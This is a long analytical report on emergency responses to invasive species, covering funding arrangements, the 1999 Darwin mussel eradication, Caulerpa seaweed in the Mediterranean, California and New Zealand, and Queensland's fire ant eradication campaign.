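The US agriculture secretary can transfer money from elsewhere in the department to fight a plant pest emergency. This can be quicker than waiting for Congress, but the secretary decides case by case after the pest has arrived, and no contract sets what growers or states will contribute. The transfers also suit farm pests better than aquatic invaders such as lake mussels. For those, the Interior Department set up a pilot rapid response fund with money from the 2021 infrastructure law. The law provided funding for five fiscal years, the last of which ended in September 2026, so the fund needs another source to continue.

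The European Union's 2014 regulation on invasive species requires a member state that detects a listed species at an early stage of invasion to notify the European Commission and start eradication within three months of the notification. The state has two months from detection to decide against eradication, and it needs robust evidence that eradication is technically unfeasible, that the costs would be disproportionate, or that the available methods would do serious harm.

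The European rule reverses the default in Australia's plant deed, under which a plan fails if the parties don't approve it in time. This makes it harder for delay to result in no action. But the rule applies only to listed species, and the regulation has no dedicated fund, so a government may be required to act before it has found the money.

### The Darwin mussel response

In March 1999 the government of Australia's Northern Territory had no plan for marine pests, no reserve fund and no cost-sharing agreement. It still removed the black-striped mussel from three marinas in Darwin within a month. *The Effectiveness of Australia's Response to the Black Striped Mussel Incursion* (Ferguson 2000) gives most of the chronology.

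| Date in 1999 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 March | Divers on a routine survey found dense mussels in Cullen Bay Marina |
| 29 March | A museum curator identified them and alerted the fisheries department |
| 30–31 March | The territory's cabinet changed the law and approved spending, and officials closed the marina |
| 1 April | Officials quarantined all three infested sites |
| 3–9 April | Crews treated the marinas with chlorine and copper sulphate |
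| 12 April | Some cleaned boats left |
| 16 April | Inspectors found live mussels on departing boats, and officials closed two marinas again |
| 18 April | Searchers found the last known live mussel |
| 23 April | All three marinas reopened |

The mussel, a relative of the zebra mussel, can produce up to 50,000 offspring within a month of settling. A survey in the second half of 1998 had found none in the harbour. By the following March, the mussels in Cullen Bay had reached 23,650 per square metre in places, according to *Outbreak of Mytilopsis sallei* (Willan, Russell and colleagues, 2000). Darwin's tides rise and fall by up to 8 metres, so the marinas had lock gates, which allowed crews to shut the mussels in and poison the water.

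Boats could spread the mussels beyond the marinas. The marinas held 223 boats, and another 197, including 57 prawn trawlers already at sea, had left during the months when they could have picked up mussels. Police and quarantine officers built a database to trace the boats, and divers checked hulls around the harbour while armed spotters watched for crocodiles.

The existing fisheries law did not list the mussel as a pest, so the cabinet added it and gave officials power to restrict movement in and out of the marinas. The cabinet set no spending limit. Officials also used the national Quarantine Act to order boats out of the water. Several other states found they had no clear power to quarantine ships.

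Chlorine left many mussels alive, but copper sulphate killed all those in the first marina where crews tried it. In total, crews used at least 160 tonnes of liquid chlorine bleach and 6 tonnes of copper sulphate, and they removed 4 tonnes of dead fish from Cullen Bay. When live mussels turned up on boats after the first reopening, searchers opened shells by hand. They found two live mussels among hundreds of thousands of dead ones, and crews added more copper in those spots.

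The Northern Territory Government's *Aquatic pest eradications* calls the result the world's first eradication of an established marine pest. The eradication cost the territory more than A$2.2 million, and the national government later agreed to repay A$998,000. About fifteen people or businesses claimed damages, but the territory rejected most of them. In September 2000, divers found the same species on an Indonesian fishing boat that the navy had brought into Darwin Harbour, so the port was still at risk.

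The Darwin mussel response is good evidence for the value of fast legal powers and open-ended money, but weaker evidence for the need for a deed. One government was willing to pay the whole bill, and its ministers could change the law in two days and had experience of organising for cyclones. If the mussels had turned up in several states at once, nobody could have relied on a single cabinet to decide.

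Ferguson reports that even in Darwin, the lack of agreed funding distracted staff from the response, because agencies were spending heavily without knowing whether anyone would repay them. He warns that the lack of agreement also threatens agencies' commitment to future responses. Australia was slow to act on this problem, and in 2024 the Ministry for Primary Industries still described the Australian deed for aquatic species as planned.

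### Where agreements break down

The plant deed covers invertebrates and diseases, but not weeds or vertebrates. It also doesn't apply to a pest that affects only one crop if that crop is worth more than A$20 million a year and its growers haven't signed. If the crop is worth less, the parties may choose to use the deed. In New Zealand, tourism businesses could join the agreement and help pay to protect the landscapes they depend on, but by 2024 none had. An industry that doesn't join may still benefit from a response that others fund.

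Unanimous voting protects each payer from an open-ended bill, but it gives each one a veto. If ten parties vote and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, all ten agree only about 60% of the time. In New Zealand, the ministry admits that discussions between industries are often lengthy and that decisions may suit the participants better than the country. The ministry also speaks for regional councils, Māori and other government agencies, and concedes that it may not represent them well.

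Under the plant deed, an industry counts as affected only if the pest attacks its crops. Other industries have no vote, even if the quarantine costs their members a lot of money. Fixing each party's share of the funding doesn't end arguments over who benefits, as Queensland's long funding disputes over fire ants show.

Compensation can also be too low to encourage reporting. The Australian plant deed doesn't cover consequential losses, which might include those from an idle packing shed. A grower is in a worse position if crews destroy a crop to contain a pest and the parties then decide that eradication isn't feasible. The parties may still agree to share the cost of reimbursement, but the usual limit is the lower of A$2.5 million and 2% of what they could have spent on a full response. In the orchard example, that is $280,000 for all the growers combined. Low payments can also lead to lawsuits,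 as they did after Florida destroyed citrus trees to fight canker.

Generous compensation encourages growers to report pests but weakens their incentive to keep them out. Suppose a grower could spend $5,000 a year on cleaning machinery and checking new plants, cutting the yearly chance of an infestation from 6% to 2%. If an infestation costs the grower $200,000, these precautions save an average of $8,000 a year and are worth the money. If the government will repay $180,000 of that loss, they save the grower only $800 a year, far less than the $5,000 they cost.

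Variable compensation could partly solve this problem by paying promptly for losses after a report but making some of the money depend on earlier precautions. But a careless grower would again have a reason to hide the pest. Australia's plant deed takes a milder approach, in which industries commit to biosecurity programmes and an owner convicted of an offence directly related to the eradication can lose reimbursement.

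The deed also offers little help once eradication fails, since it allows a transition to long-term management that normally lasts no more than 12 months. Plant Health Australia has pointed to a gap in national coordination for nationally significant pests that nobody expects to eradicate. Parties may be slow to admit that eradication has failed because they will lose shared funding when they do.

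The case for cost-sharing deeds rests mainly on this kind of reasoning and on individual responses, not on measured results. Plant Health Australia's *Emergency Plant Pest Response Deed* credits the deed with significantly increasing the country's capacity to respond, but the company administers the deed and doesn't compare response times before and after 2005. Written preparedness did not clearly predict success in 136 eradication campaigns, which is a reason for caution, though a written plan is different from a contract that releases money.

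A useful evaluation would compare the days from first report to approved funding for similar pests with and without a deed. It would also have to include pests that agencies decided not to fight, in case deeds simply screen out the difficult ones.

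## Acting within weeks or waiting for years: Caulerpa taxifolia in California and the Mediterranean

*Caulerpa taxifolia* is a green seaweed from warm seas that is popular with aquarium keepers. An aquarium strain began growing off Monaco in 1984, and nobody removed it while the patch was small. By the end of 2000 it had colonised about 13,100 hectares of seabed in six Mediterranean countries. In June 2000 divers found the same strain in southern California, where crews started treating it 17 days later and eventually eradicated it.

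Californian officials, who presented their response as a model for others, acted quickly. They also had years of warning from Europe, and the infestation was in nearly enclosed water. Those advantages probably mattered more than the exact number of days they took to respond.

### How the alga spreads

The alga grows across the seabed by runners called stolons, which produce fronds. A fragment about 1.2 cm long can grow into a new alga, according to the fact sheet *Mediterranean clone of caulerpa*, and boats and fishing gear carry fragments to new places. IUCN, the international conservation union, reports that researchers have found only male reproductive cells in the Mediterranean, so the strain seems to spread there entirely by fragments.

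Ruesink and Collado-Vides, in *Modeling the increase and control of Caulerpa taxifolia, an invasive marine macroalga* (2006), built a population model from published measurements. In the sea, stolons grow about 4.6 mm a day in summer, half that in spring and autumn, and not at all in winter. At that rate the edge of a patch moves outward by about 84 cm a year, and a round patch of 1 square metre would cover about 70 square metres after five years. The patch off Monaco covered about 10,000 square metres. Fragments that started new patches nearby must account for nearly all of the difference.

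The model best matched field records with 2.5 new patches each summer for every square metre of existing alga. Where nobody tried to control it, the alga's area typically grew 4-fold to 14-fold a year.

### The patch below the museum

Sugden (2000) recounts in *Doughnuts with the Prince* that the first patch, no more than a metre square, grew on the seabed directly below Monaco's Oceanographic Museum, then directed by Jacques Cousteau. The museum had displayed the species in its tropical tanks for years. In *Introduction of the tropical alga Caulerpa taxifolia and its invasion*, Meinesz and Hesse (1991) concluded that the alga had escaped by accident and reported that it survived winter water of 11 to 13°C.

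Genetic evidence weighs against the suggestion, made by opponents of this account, that the alga migrated from the Red Sea by itself. The *Species Regional Summary* in NEMESIS, a database of marine introductions, reports that the Mediterranean strain is identical to one in many public and private aquariums and closely related to wild plants from Moreton Bay in Australia. Genetics alone can't show which aquarium released it, but the position of the first patch makes the museum by far the most likely source.

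Researchers also argued about how much harm the alga did. Verlaque and Fritayre (1994) found that species-poor meadows of the alga were replacing rich communities of native algae along the coast near Nice. They predicted a drastic loss of diversity if the meadows spread across large areas of the Mediterranean. The local damage was well supported, but the predicted wider loss depended on whether the alga kept spreading and stayed dense.

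| Year | Affected area in the Mediterranean | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1 square metre | |
| 1989 | About 1 hectare | 6-fold |
| 1990 | 3 hectares | 3-fold |
| 1991 | 30 hectares | 10-fold |
| 1992 | 427 hectares | 14-fold |
| 1993 | Over 1,300 hectares | 3-fold |
| 2000 | About 13,100 hectares | 1.4-fold |

Some of the increase in the early 1990s probably came from better searching, since few people knew about the alga before 1989. But the alga was clearly spreading fast. In July 1990 it appeared at Cap Martin, 5 km east of Monaco, and in September near Toulon, 150 km to the west.

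Alexandre Meinesz, a marine biologist in Nice, tried to get someone to remove the alga. Times Higher Education's *Green menance in a sea of red tape* reports that local authorities in France and Monaco each denied that it was in their jurisdiction. A French action plan followed. According to GIS Posidonie (2013), a French marine research group, it covered research into the alga's origin and effects, monitoring, prevention, and removal at selected sensitive sites. Limited removal was reasonable once the alga covered hundreds of hectares. Knowing its origin could also help prevent further escapes, but removal could have begun without that knowledge.

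### Could someone have removed it in 1984?

A few divers could have covered the known patch with one sheet of plastic. If it grew steadily from 1 square metre to a hectare in five years, it was still no larger in early 1988 than the infestation that crews later eradicated in California. Removal was probably physically possible for several years.

At sixfold yearly growth, removing five-sixths of the alga each year would only have held it steady. In Ruesink and Collado-Vides's model, the alga disappeared only if crews removed 99% of established patches and 99% of fragments every year. This target is high partly because the small patches that crews miss grow fastest in proportion to their size. The researchers thought such an effort would be feasible only in the first few years of an invasion.

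Early removal would probably have worked against the 1984 patch, but keeping the alga out of the Mediterranean would also have required controls on aquariums. Aquariums, including the museum's, still held the strain, so it could have escaped again. Nobody determined how far the infestation extended in 1984, so there may have been more than one patch, and pieces could have drifted away because the site was fairly exposed.

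The harder problem was knowing that the patch mattered. In 1984 this strain had no record as an invader, and people could reasonably have expected a tropical alga to die in winter, so removing it would have been a precaution. By 1989 or 1990 there was much less reason to leave it alone, but removing it would have been at least ten times as large a job as the one California later faced.

### Seventeen days in California

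On 12 June 2000, divers were mapping eelgrass for a power plant in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, north of San Diego, when their team leader noticed an alga that didn't belong there. Within three days, specimens were on their way to specialists. *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia* (Anderson, 2005) is the main account of what followed. Agencies met on 15 and 18 June and agreed to try eradication, and treatment began on 29 June. In July, a second, smaller infestation turned up in two basins of Huntington Harbour, near Los Angeles.

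As in Darwin the year before, nobody had set money aside. An official at the regional water board treated the alga as if it were an oil spill, which released $100,000 from a clean-up fund almost at once. The company that ran the power plant helped pay for the first treatments. The coordinating group, the Southern California Caulerpa Action Team, had no legal authority or budget of its own.

The team also needed a way to kill the alga. Apart from paints for boat hulls, no product was federally registered for use against marine algae. Researchers tried several aquatic herbicides and household bleach on the alga in small containers, and only bleach visibly damaged it within a few hours. Trial dredging in uninfested areas stirred up so much sediment that divers couldn't see. State pesticide regulators then authorised the use of chlorine as research, and the oil-spill classification helped speed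 up the permits.

Divers placed plastic frames over the larger patches, covered them with black PVC sheeting and sealed the edges with bags of gravel. They then pumped in concentrated bleach through capped ports. The sheets, which ranged from about 1 to 500 square metres, kept fragments in, held the chlorine against the alga and shut out light. For small patches, divers soon switched to solid chlorine tablets, which were much easier to handle, placed under a sheet laid directly over the alga.

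People also fished, jet-skied and wakeboarded in the lagoon, and all three activities could break up the alga and spread it. After long negotiations with a watersports business and other users, the city banned anchoring and fishing in the infested eastern basin and closed its worst-affected corner to most boats.

Some algae specialists wanted to study how the alga would grow in California before anyone killed it. Others doubted that eradication was possible. Early in 2002, six members of an 11-scientist review panel put the chance of success below 50%, and the other five put it at around 80%. By then divers were finding only a few square metres of alga in the whole lagoon.

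### Looking for the last fragments

At the start, the alga covered an estimated 1,047 square metres of Agua Hedionda. Later finds brought the total to about 1,300 square metres, scattered over 42.3 hectares of lagoon. Divers searched the lagoon by swimming along parallel lines 1 metre apart. They found 308 square metres of the alga in spring and summer 2001, 34 that autumn and 0.4 in summer 2002. They last found it at Agua Hedionda on 11 September 2002, and at Huntington Harbour that November.

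The crews also tested their treatment by keeping sediment cores from under the sheets in good growing conditions. After more than ten weeks, no *Caulerpa* had grown in them, while fronds planted in untreated cores kept growing. Native eelgrass seedlings came up in several of the treated cores.

To measure how much the divers missed, staff hid plastic *Caulerpa* on the lagoon floor. Woodfield and Merkel (2006), in *Eradication and Surveillance of Caulerpa taxifolia within Agua Hedionda Lagoon, Carlsbad, California*, report that divers found 48–66% of the ordinary decoys in 2005, and 89 of 90 metre-wide decoys over the whole programme. After the divers had completed seven full surveys without finding any *Caulerpa*, Woodfield and Merkel estimated the certainty of eradication at 97.71% under the worst conditions and 99.86% under average ones.

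If each survey finds 42% of small patches, seven independent surveys would all miss a given patch about 2% of the time, which is close to the worst-case figure. But at the stolon growth rate measured in the Mediterranean, a surviving piece would have been over a metre wide within about a year, and divers would then have been very unlikely to miss it. The estimates may therefore be too cautious.

Officials declared both sites free of the alga on 12 July 2006. The Los Angeles Times' *Invasive algae species in Newport Harbor is not 100% gone* (2022) puts the total cost at $7.7 million, not counting staff time. Agua Hedionda alone had cost about $3.34 million by the end of 2005. That is $26 million per hectare of alga, but only about $79,000 per hectare of lagoon over which it was scattered. The second figure better reflects the work, because crews had to search all the ground between patches.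 Surveys accounted for most of the roughly $524,000 spent in 2005, and they found no alga.

### What made the difference

Two Mediterranean infestations were smaller than Agua Hedionda's when discovered, and control failed at both, so small size alone doesn't explain the California result.

| Place | Area at start | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallorca, Spain | 250 square metres (1992) | Underwater vacuum and copper | 65 hectares in 2000 |
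| Elba, Italy | 600 square metres (1993) | Early removal by hand | 51 hectares in 2000 |
| Agua Hedionda, California | 1,047 square metres (2000) | Sheeting and chlorine | None found after September 2002 |
| Hvar, Croatia | 7 hectares (1995) | Black plastic over outlying colonies | 40 hectares in 2000 |

The Mediterranean efforts slowed the alga's growth to between 1.4-fold and 2.7-fold a year. They differed from the Californian effort in method, in how open the water was, and probably in thoroughness, so we can't tell from these four cases how much each difference affected the outcome.

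A third eradication, in South Australia, suggests that enclosure was important. Crews there cleared the alga from an artificial saltwater lake 7 km long and a few hundred metres wide, which held far more water than the site at Huntington Harbour. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture, they used fresh water to kill the alga by osmotic shock, which is hard to do on an open coast. In New South Wales, the alga was already widespread when people first noticed it. Crews there have used salt to clear patches of up to a few hectares, but the state never had a realistic chance of eradicating it.

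The decision not to wait for years probably mattered more than responding in 17 days. The alga had probably been in Agua Hedionda for at least four years before anyone noticed it. Even with fast summer growth, its area would have increased by perhaps 10–20% in 17 days. A year of study before treatment would have let it grow about sixfold, to more than 6,000 square metres, while tides carried pieces towards the ocean.

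Warnings from Europe helped the agencies avoid that year. A federal task force had reviewed the threat in 1998, the government had listed the strain as a noxious weed in 1999, and Meinesz's book about the Mediterranean invasion had just come out in English. The listing banned imports and interstate trade but brought no emergency money. It probably helped mainly by making officials from several agencies aware of what the alga could do, so they agreed on eradication within a week. Anderson thinks this awareness saved weeks or months.

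California also had some luck. Trained divers were already working in the lagoon, a company with a direct interest could pay, and one official was willing to stretch the definition of a spill. Monaco in 1984 did not have the warning that California had, so comparing the two cases is a poor way to judge the effect of speed alone.

### The Mediterranean decline

By 2010 French marine biologists were reporting that the alga had retreated along the whole French coast. In 2011 about twenty professional and amateur divers searched nearly 65 hectares at 15 sites along the Maures coast, east of Toulon, and confirmed the retreat at most of them. Local removal can't explain a decline on that scale. The recorded Mediterranean total had reached over 17,000 hectares, but this is probably the area the alga had spread to rather than the area where it was still growing.

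The decline makes some of the Californian claims look too strong. The Southern California Caulerpa Action Team's *Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication* (2006), which announced the success, described the loss of native life in the Mediterranean as permanent and quoted a federal official who said the alga would have "irreversibly changed" California's coast. Nobody knows whether the alga would have spread far outside the lagoon, or how long it would have lasted.

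Acting early can still be the better policy even if the invader later declines on its own. Suppose an invader does the same damage every year for 20 years and then disappears. At a 5% discount rate, preventing that damage is worth about 62% as much as preventing it forever. If the benefits of eradication comfortably exceed its cost when the damage is assumed to be permanent, it would still be worthwhile. Officials in 2000 also couldn't have known that a decline was coming.

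### Newer incursions in California

A related species, *Caulerpa prolifera*, has since turned up in two Californian bays. Divers from a local conservation group found it in early 2021 in Newport Bay, where it probably arrived when someone dumped aquarium water. Orange County Coastkeeper's *Caulerpa Prolifera Invasion* reports that removal was harder than expected because parts of the patch broke up and became buried in sand. By March 2022 agencies had spent about $640,000 and expected to need another $285,000 to finish the first phase. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Report Sightings of Caulerpa* says that recent surveys have found no new growth but that only long-term surveys can confirm eradication.

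The Port of San Diego declared a local emergency in November 2023 over the second infestation, in the Coronado Cays in San Diego Bay. In early 2026 the port extended the emergency for the eighteenth time, to 15 March, and received another $200,000 for surveys and removal. California's 2001 ban had covered nine *Caulerpa* species. In January 2024 the state began banning the whole genus, so officials and shops no longer have to tell similar species apart.

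### New Zealand's late find

New Zealand found two other species, *Caulerpa brachypus* and *Caulerpa parvifolia*, at Aotea Great Barrier Island in July 2021. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Why exotic caulerpa is a risk to NZ* says the amount of alga suggested it had been in the country for several years. That December, scientific advisers concluded that the infestation was already larger than any ever eradicated, and recommended suppressing and containing it. By August 2024 the alga covered more than 1,500 hectares. The country has spent or allocated over NZ$31 million on it.

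Much of the *Caulerpa* then vanished, and some places with 90–100% cover had almost none left, according to RNZ's *Caulerpa makes dramatic retreat in areas* (2026). In the Bay of Islands, the decline followed a cyclone in April 2025, and officials suspected that sediment had buried the alga and cut off its light. But it also declined around the Mokohinau Islands, where the water is very clear.

Later research suggests bright light as another possible cause. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Scientific research and technical advice* summarises an August 2026 study in which it triggered both sexual reproduction and die-offs in *C. parvifolia*. A September 2026 study found that the die-offs are temporary and that populations are rebounding, mostly on rock and reef. The alga appears to do little harm at its present densities. In soft sediment, one study found more species among the alga than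 in native seagrass or on bare seabed, though dense growth could threaten seagrass where young snapper live.

The New Zealand Government's *$6 million caulerpa removal tool shows promise in Northland* (2026) describes a remotely operated dredge built to cut and suck up thick mats. The dredge worked mechanically in trials in mid-2026, but the retreat had left only sparse alga at the test site. It may still be useful if the mats return.

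Removing exotic Caulerpa completely from New Zealand isn't feasible with current methods, but crews can still treat new patches. Northland Regional Council's *Small patch of exotic Caulerpa detected and treated in Whangārei Harbour* (June 2026) reported that divers on a routine search had found a patch about a metre wide near the harbour entrance. They covered it with a mat and put chlorine underneath, much as the Californian crews had done. Follow-up dives had found no more by the time of the announcement.

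## Sustaining a long campaign: red imported fire ants in Queensland

Queensland has been trying to eradicate the red imported fire ant for more than 25 years, and the infested area has grown more than tenfold in that time. The campaign is so far failing to eradicate the ants, but it has probably kept them out of most of Australia, which may be worth more than the campaign has cost.

The ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, comes from South America. When something disturbs a nest, the workers swarm out and sting repeatedly, and some people have fatal allergic reactions. The ants also injure livestock, damage crops and short out electrical equipment. The United States gave up on eradicating them in 1978.

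### Nine incursions and eight eradications

Officials found fire ants in Brisbane on 22 February 2001. Scott-Orr, Gruber and Zacharin (2021), in *National Red Imported Fire Ant Eradication Program Strategic Review August 2021*, say the ants had probably been there since about 1992. According to the National Fire Ant Eradication Program's *How fire ants arrived in Australia*, they may have arrived up to 20 years before they were detected.

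Brisbane had two separate populations of fire ants. The one at the Port of Brisbane came with a shipping container from Florida, and the one at Richlands, in the west of the city, probably came with ceramic pots from Texas. *How hitchhiking by fire ants, Solenopsis invicta* (Wylie, Wills and colleagues, 2026) lists nine genetically distinct incursions into Australia up to 2025.

| Found | Place | Likely origin | Declared eradicated |
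|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Port of Brisbane | United States | 2012 |
| 2001 | Richlands, Brisbane | United States | Not eradicated |
| 2006 | Yarwun, Queensland | Argentina | 2010 |
| 2013 | Port of Gladstone, Queensland | United States | 2016 |
| 2014 | Port Botany, Sydney | Argentina | 2016 |
| 2015 | Brisbane Airport | United States | 2019 |
| 2016 | Port of Brisbane | Argentina | 2019 |
| 2019 | Port of Fremantle, Western Australia | China | 2022 |
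| 2021 | Port of Brisbane | United States | 2024 |

Most of the later incursions were at ports of entry, and crews usually found the last nest in the same year or the next. The 2001 port infestation makes a better comparison with Richlands, because the same programme started fighting both in the same year. The port infestation covered more than 8,300 hectares, and as of 2021 nobody had eradicated ants from a larger area. Richlands covered between 28,000 and 71,000 hectares. Such a wide range suggests that nobody knew where the infestation ended, which was another problem.

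### How the ants spread

Some fire ant colonies have one queen and others have many. Young queens from single-queen colonies fly off to start new nests. About 90% land within 500 metres and 99% within 2 km, but a few go 5 km or more with the wind. Multi-queen colonies mostly spread on foot, by up to 30 metres a year, but they can reach 5,000 mounds per hectare, ten times the density of single-queen colonies. On one 70-hectare property in south-east Queensland, surveyors found no fire ants in 2005 and an estimated 32,000 mounds in 2010.

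People carry both kinds much farther. A clump of soil containing a queen and 10 to 25 workers is enough to start a colony. In 2025 a consignment of bricks took fire ants about 1,000 km from Brisbane to a mine in central Queensland.

The programme therefore regulates how businesses store, treat and move soil, turf, hay, mulch and potted plants. Inspectors audit compliance, and in the second half of 2020 they found breaches in 44% of 50 checks on nurseries and 41% of 34 checks on hay producers. They choose which businesses to audit, so the rates across each industry may differ.

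### Killing and finding nests

The main treatment is a bait of corn grit and soybean oil, which helicopters or ground crews scatter over large areas. It usually contains an insect growth regulator, which stops the colony from reproducing. The chemical breaks down within a day and works slowly, so the standard treatment is six rounds, 6 to 14 weeks apart. Because of weather and other delays, the six rounds usually take about two years.

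Staff can also use toxic baits, which act faster, or inject insecticide into a nest. Treating single nests protects the people nearby, but Scott-Orr and colleagues concluded that it had no effect on how common the ants were in the surrounding area.

The programme rates its search methods by the share of nests they find:

| Method | Nests found | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained dogs | Over 95% | Can search only small areas |
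| People on foot | About 80% | Miss small, new nests |
| Aerial imaging | About 50% | Needs open ground, cool months and nests usually at least a year old |

Aerial imaging can still be the best choice because it covers more ground. If a 2,500-hectare block contains one nest, flying over the whole block gives a 50% chance of finding it. If crews can walk only 250 hectares, they have a 10% chance of searching the area with the nest and an 80% chance of finding it if they do, or 8% overall.

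### How close the early campaign came

By 2003 baiting had reduced the ants so much that governments expected the programme to succeed and severely cut its funding. The ants then recovered. Jonathan Keith and Daniel Spring built a computer model to reconstruct what had happened. Keith, Spring and Kompas (2019) summarise and extend the model in *Delimiting a species’ geographic range using posterior sampling and computational geometry*.

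The model represents every nest individually, with a location, a founding date and a parent nest. It starts from the nests people found and adds undetected ones to make a complete history. A history is more plausible if, for example, new nests are a shorter flight from their parents, and less plausible if it places many undetected nests where crews searched thoroughly. The researchers used Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw thousands of histories in proportion to how well they fit the records.

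These reconstructions suggest that the programme was close to eradication by 2004. The population recovered largely because some of it lay outside the treated area. In June 2007 people found colonies at Amberley, south-west of Brisbane, where the ants had been spreading undetected for years. The model also indicates undetected nests in the eastern part of the infestation around the same time.

This changes the usual lesson about the funding cut, because more baiting in the known area would not have reached the ants at Amberley. Extra money could have prevented the recovery only if the programme had spent some of it searching farther out, which it did little of in those years.

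"Close to eradication" is also a judgement made in hindsight. The model placed ants at Amberley in 2004 using records of nests found there later, which managers did not have at the time.

Fire ants multiply so quickly that even a small missed population matters. In later work, the researchers assumed that each nest founds about three more a year.

Keith and colleagues also used the model to estimate the boundary of the infestation in April 2015. They drew a shape around all the nests in each history and mapped the ground that fell inside any meaningful share of these shapes. Their most cautious boundary, at 99.9%, matched the outer limit of the programme's aerial searches along most of its length. They concluded that the programme had found the edge of the infestation, except in a few places that needed modest extensions.

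In winter 2017, surveyors checked only about 200 hectares at 17 sites and found two infestations 10–11 km beyond the nearest known nests. Scott-Orr and colleagues think the ants had spread during a two-year wait for new funding. At an estimated 4.8 km a year, the ants would have spread about 10 km over two years. This explanation is plausible, but an error in the 2015 boundary could also account for the finds.

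### Spending, area and repeated reviews

| Period | National programme funding | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2017 | A$367 million spent | 28,000–71,000 hectares infested in 2001; 341,000 in the operational zone by 2015 |
| 2017–2021 | A$202 million spent | Operational area grew from 500,000 to 748,000 hectares |
| 2023–2027 | A$593 million budgeted | Infestation of more than 830,000 hectares in 2026 |

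The operational area includes clean ground around the nests, so these figures show the direction of change better than its exact size.

According to a chronology by the National Fire Ant Eradication Program (2023), independent reviewers praised the campaign's progress in 2002 but suggested switching to containment if the ants were still there after 2004. In 2010, reviewers found the methods inadequate and recommended containment while researchers improved them. In 2016, reviewers saw "a small window of opportunity left" for eradication, but not on the existing budget of A$19 million a year.

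Governments responded in 2017 with a ten-year plan and shared its A$411 million cost. They based the budget on the smaller area mapped in 2015. The plan provided A$41 million a year, or about A$82 per hectare of the operational area in the first year. By the fourth year, this had fallen to A$55 per hectare because the area had grown. Managers brought forward money from later years to keep up.

The plan started with farmland in the west and left most of greater Brisbane until later. Between 2017 and 2020, yearly reports of infested sites fell from 176 to 47 in the first area to get widespread baiting, but rose from 3,519 to 9,674 in the areas left until later. Reports depend partly on how many people are looking, but the contrast is decent evidence that baiting works and that postponing it around Brisbane let the ants spread.

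Even in the priority areas, crews missed 2–5% of the land in each round in 2020–21. Repeated rounds may not fill these gaps, because many have lasting causes. For example, the permits for the bait excluded some crops, and some landholders refused treatment. Refusals, locked gates, dogs and threats against staff accounted for about 17% of the untreated land. Most places where ants survived repeated baiting were within 2 km of an earlier gap.

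Scott-Orr and colleagues found no evidence that the baits endanger people or other mammals when crews follow the permit conditions, though some of the toxic baits can harm aquatic wildlife. The programme sometimes used police escorts to enter properties where owners had unreasonably refused access.

A 2021 review concluded that the ten-year plan could neither eradicate nor contain the ants within its budget. It was unclear whether eradication was still technically feasible, but the review recommended trying. It proposed spending A$200–300 million a year on the national programme, with Queensland agencies, councils, businesses and others spending a further A$100–250 million a year.

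### The current plan and the position in late 2026

The National Fire Ant Eradication Program's *Fire ant response plan* describes an A$592.84 million plan for 2023–27 that works inward from the edge of the infestation. The budget averages A$148 million a year, well below what the 2021 review recommended. The government kept the full plan confidential, but the Invasive Species Council published leaked copies in *National Fire Ant Eradication Program Response Plan 2023-27 and Appendices*.

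In April 2024, a Senate inquiry recommended that governments check whether funding was sufficient to eradicate the ants by 2032, and then provide the necessary money without interruption (Senate Rural and Regional Affairs and Transport References Committee, *Red imported fire ants in Australia*, 2024). The inquiry also criticised the programme's lack of transparency and its treatment of outside researchers (Alsop, *Senate report calls for moves to limit spread of fire ants*, 2024). Its chair said the national government supported most of the recommendations (Great Southern Herald, *Authorities cop fire over response to ant super pest*).

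The programme still aims to make Australia free of fire ants by 2032. *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (2026), the consultancy GHD's review of the first two years under the new plan, rates the programme "Amber", meaning that success appears feasible but significant problems need attention. Surveillance and compliance work had increased, but treatment was behind target even though the programme appeared to have underspent its budget. This suggests that by then money was not the only constraint on treatment.

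The rating provides little evidence about whether eradication is possible, because Queensland's agriculture department excluded technical feasibility, costs and benefits from the review. GHD also warned that uncertainty over funding after 2027 was already affecting staffing and purchasing.

New infestations in Sydney are adding to the work. In October 2026 officials restricted the movement of high-risk material for kilometres around a Sydney logistics centre where they had found fire ants, according to The Queenslander's *Lockdown called after super pest found in city facility* (2026). The following month they found another infestation at an industrial site in Auburn, in western Sydney. The Queenslander's *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced* (2026) reports that this infestation included the first multi-queen colony detected in New South Wales and could have been there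 for a year. The state's agriculture minister said the ants had probably arrived with an import from overseas. Australia would therefore still need surveillance and rapid response even if Queensland eradicated its fire ants.

### How much the campaign has slowed the ants

The main argument for continuing the campaign is that fire ants have spread about 5 km a year in Queensland, compared with 48 km in the United States and 80 km in China. The infested area grows with the square of the rate of spread, so ants spreading at the American rate would occupy about 90 times as much ground in the same time. Scott-Orr and colleagues cite an estimate that without control the ants would have spread across 69 million hectares of Queensland and New South Wales by 2016.

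The comparison probably overstates the programme's effect. If the ants arrived in 1992, they spread for nine years without control and still occupied at most 71,000 hectares. A circle of that area has a radius of 15 km, so they advanced by less than 2 km a year, which is slower than they later spread under control.

Invasions often accelerate. The ants reached Alabama in 1933 and had spread to ten southern states by 1953, largely because people moved turf and ornamental plants. Movement controls in Queensland may have prevented a similar acceleration. The programme has probably slowed the ants a lot, but nobody knows how fast they would have spread in Australia without it.

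### What the damage estimates assume

Estimates of the damage from uncontrolled fire ants vary widely. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Red imported fire ants* puts losses at A$8.5 billion over 70 years, in 2012 dollars. CEBRA, a biosecurity research centre at the University of Melbourne, told the Senate inquiry that damage could be A$40 billion to over A$60 billion in 30 years. Scott-Orr and colleagues use a figure of nearly A$2 billion a year.

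Much of this comes from experience elsewhere. Wylie (2016), in *Red Imported Fire Ant in Australia*, extrapolated from spending and damage in places the ants had already invaded. Some of the arithmetic is also rough. The 2021 review reports a yearly loss of A$200 million to wheat growers, based on a 10% fall in their gross margins. But A$200 million is 10% of the crop's total value, and growers' margins are smaller than their sales, so a 10% fall in margins would be a smaller loss.

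The benefit–cost ratios vary even more. The department's model produced a ratio of 66 to 1, but only if aerial imaging was highly sensitive. In that scenario, spending A$10.5 million a year, 90% of it on aerial searches, eradicated the ants in about ten years. But the programme did not routinely use aerial imaging from mid-2015 until 2021, and the new system found only about half the nests in its 2020 trials.

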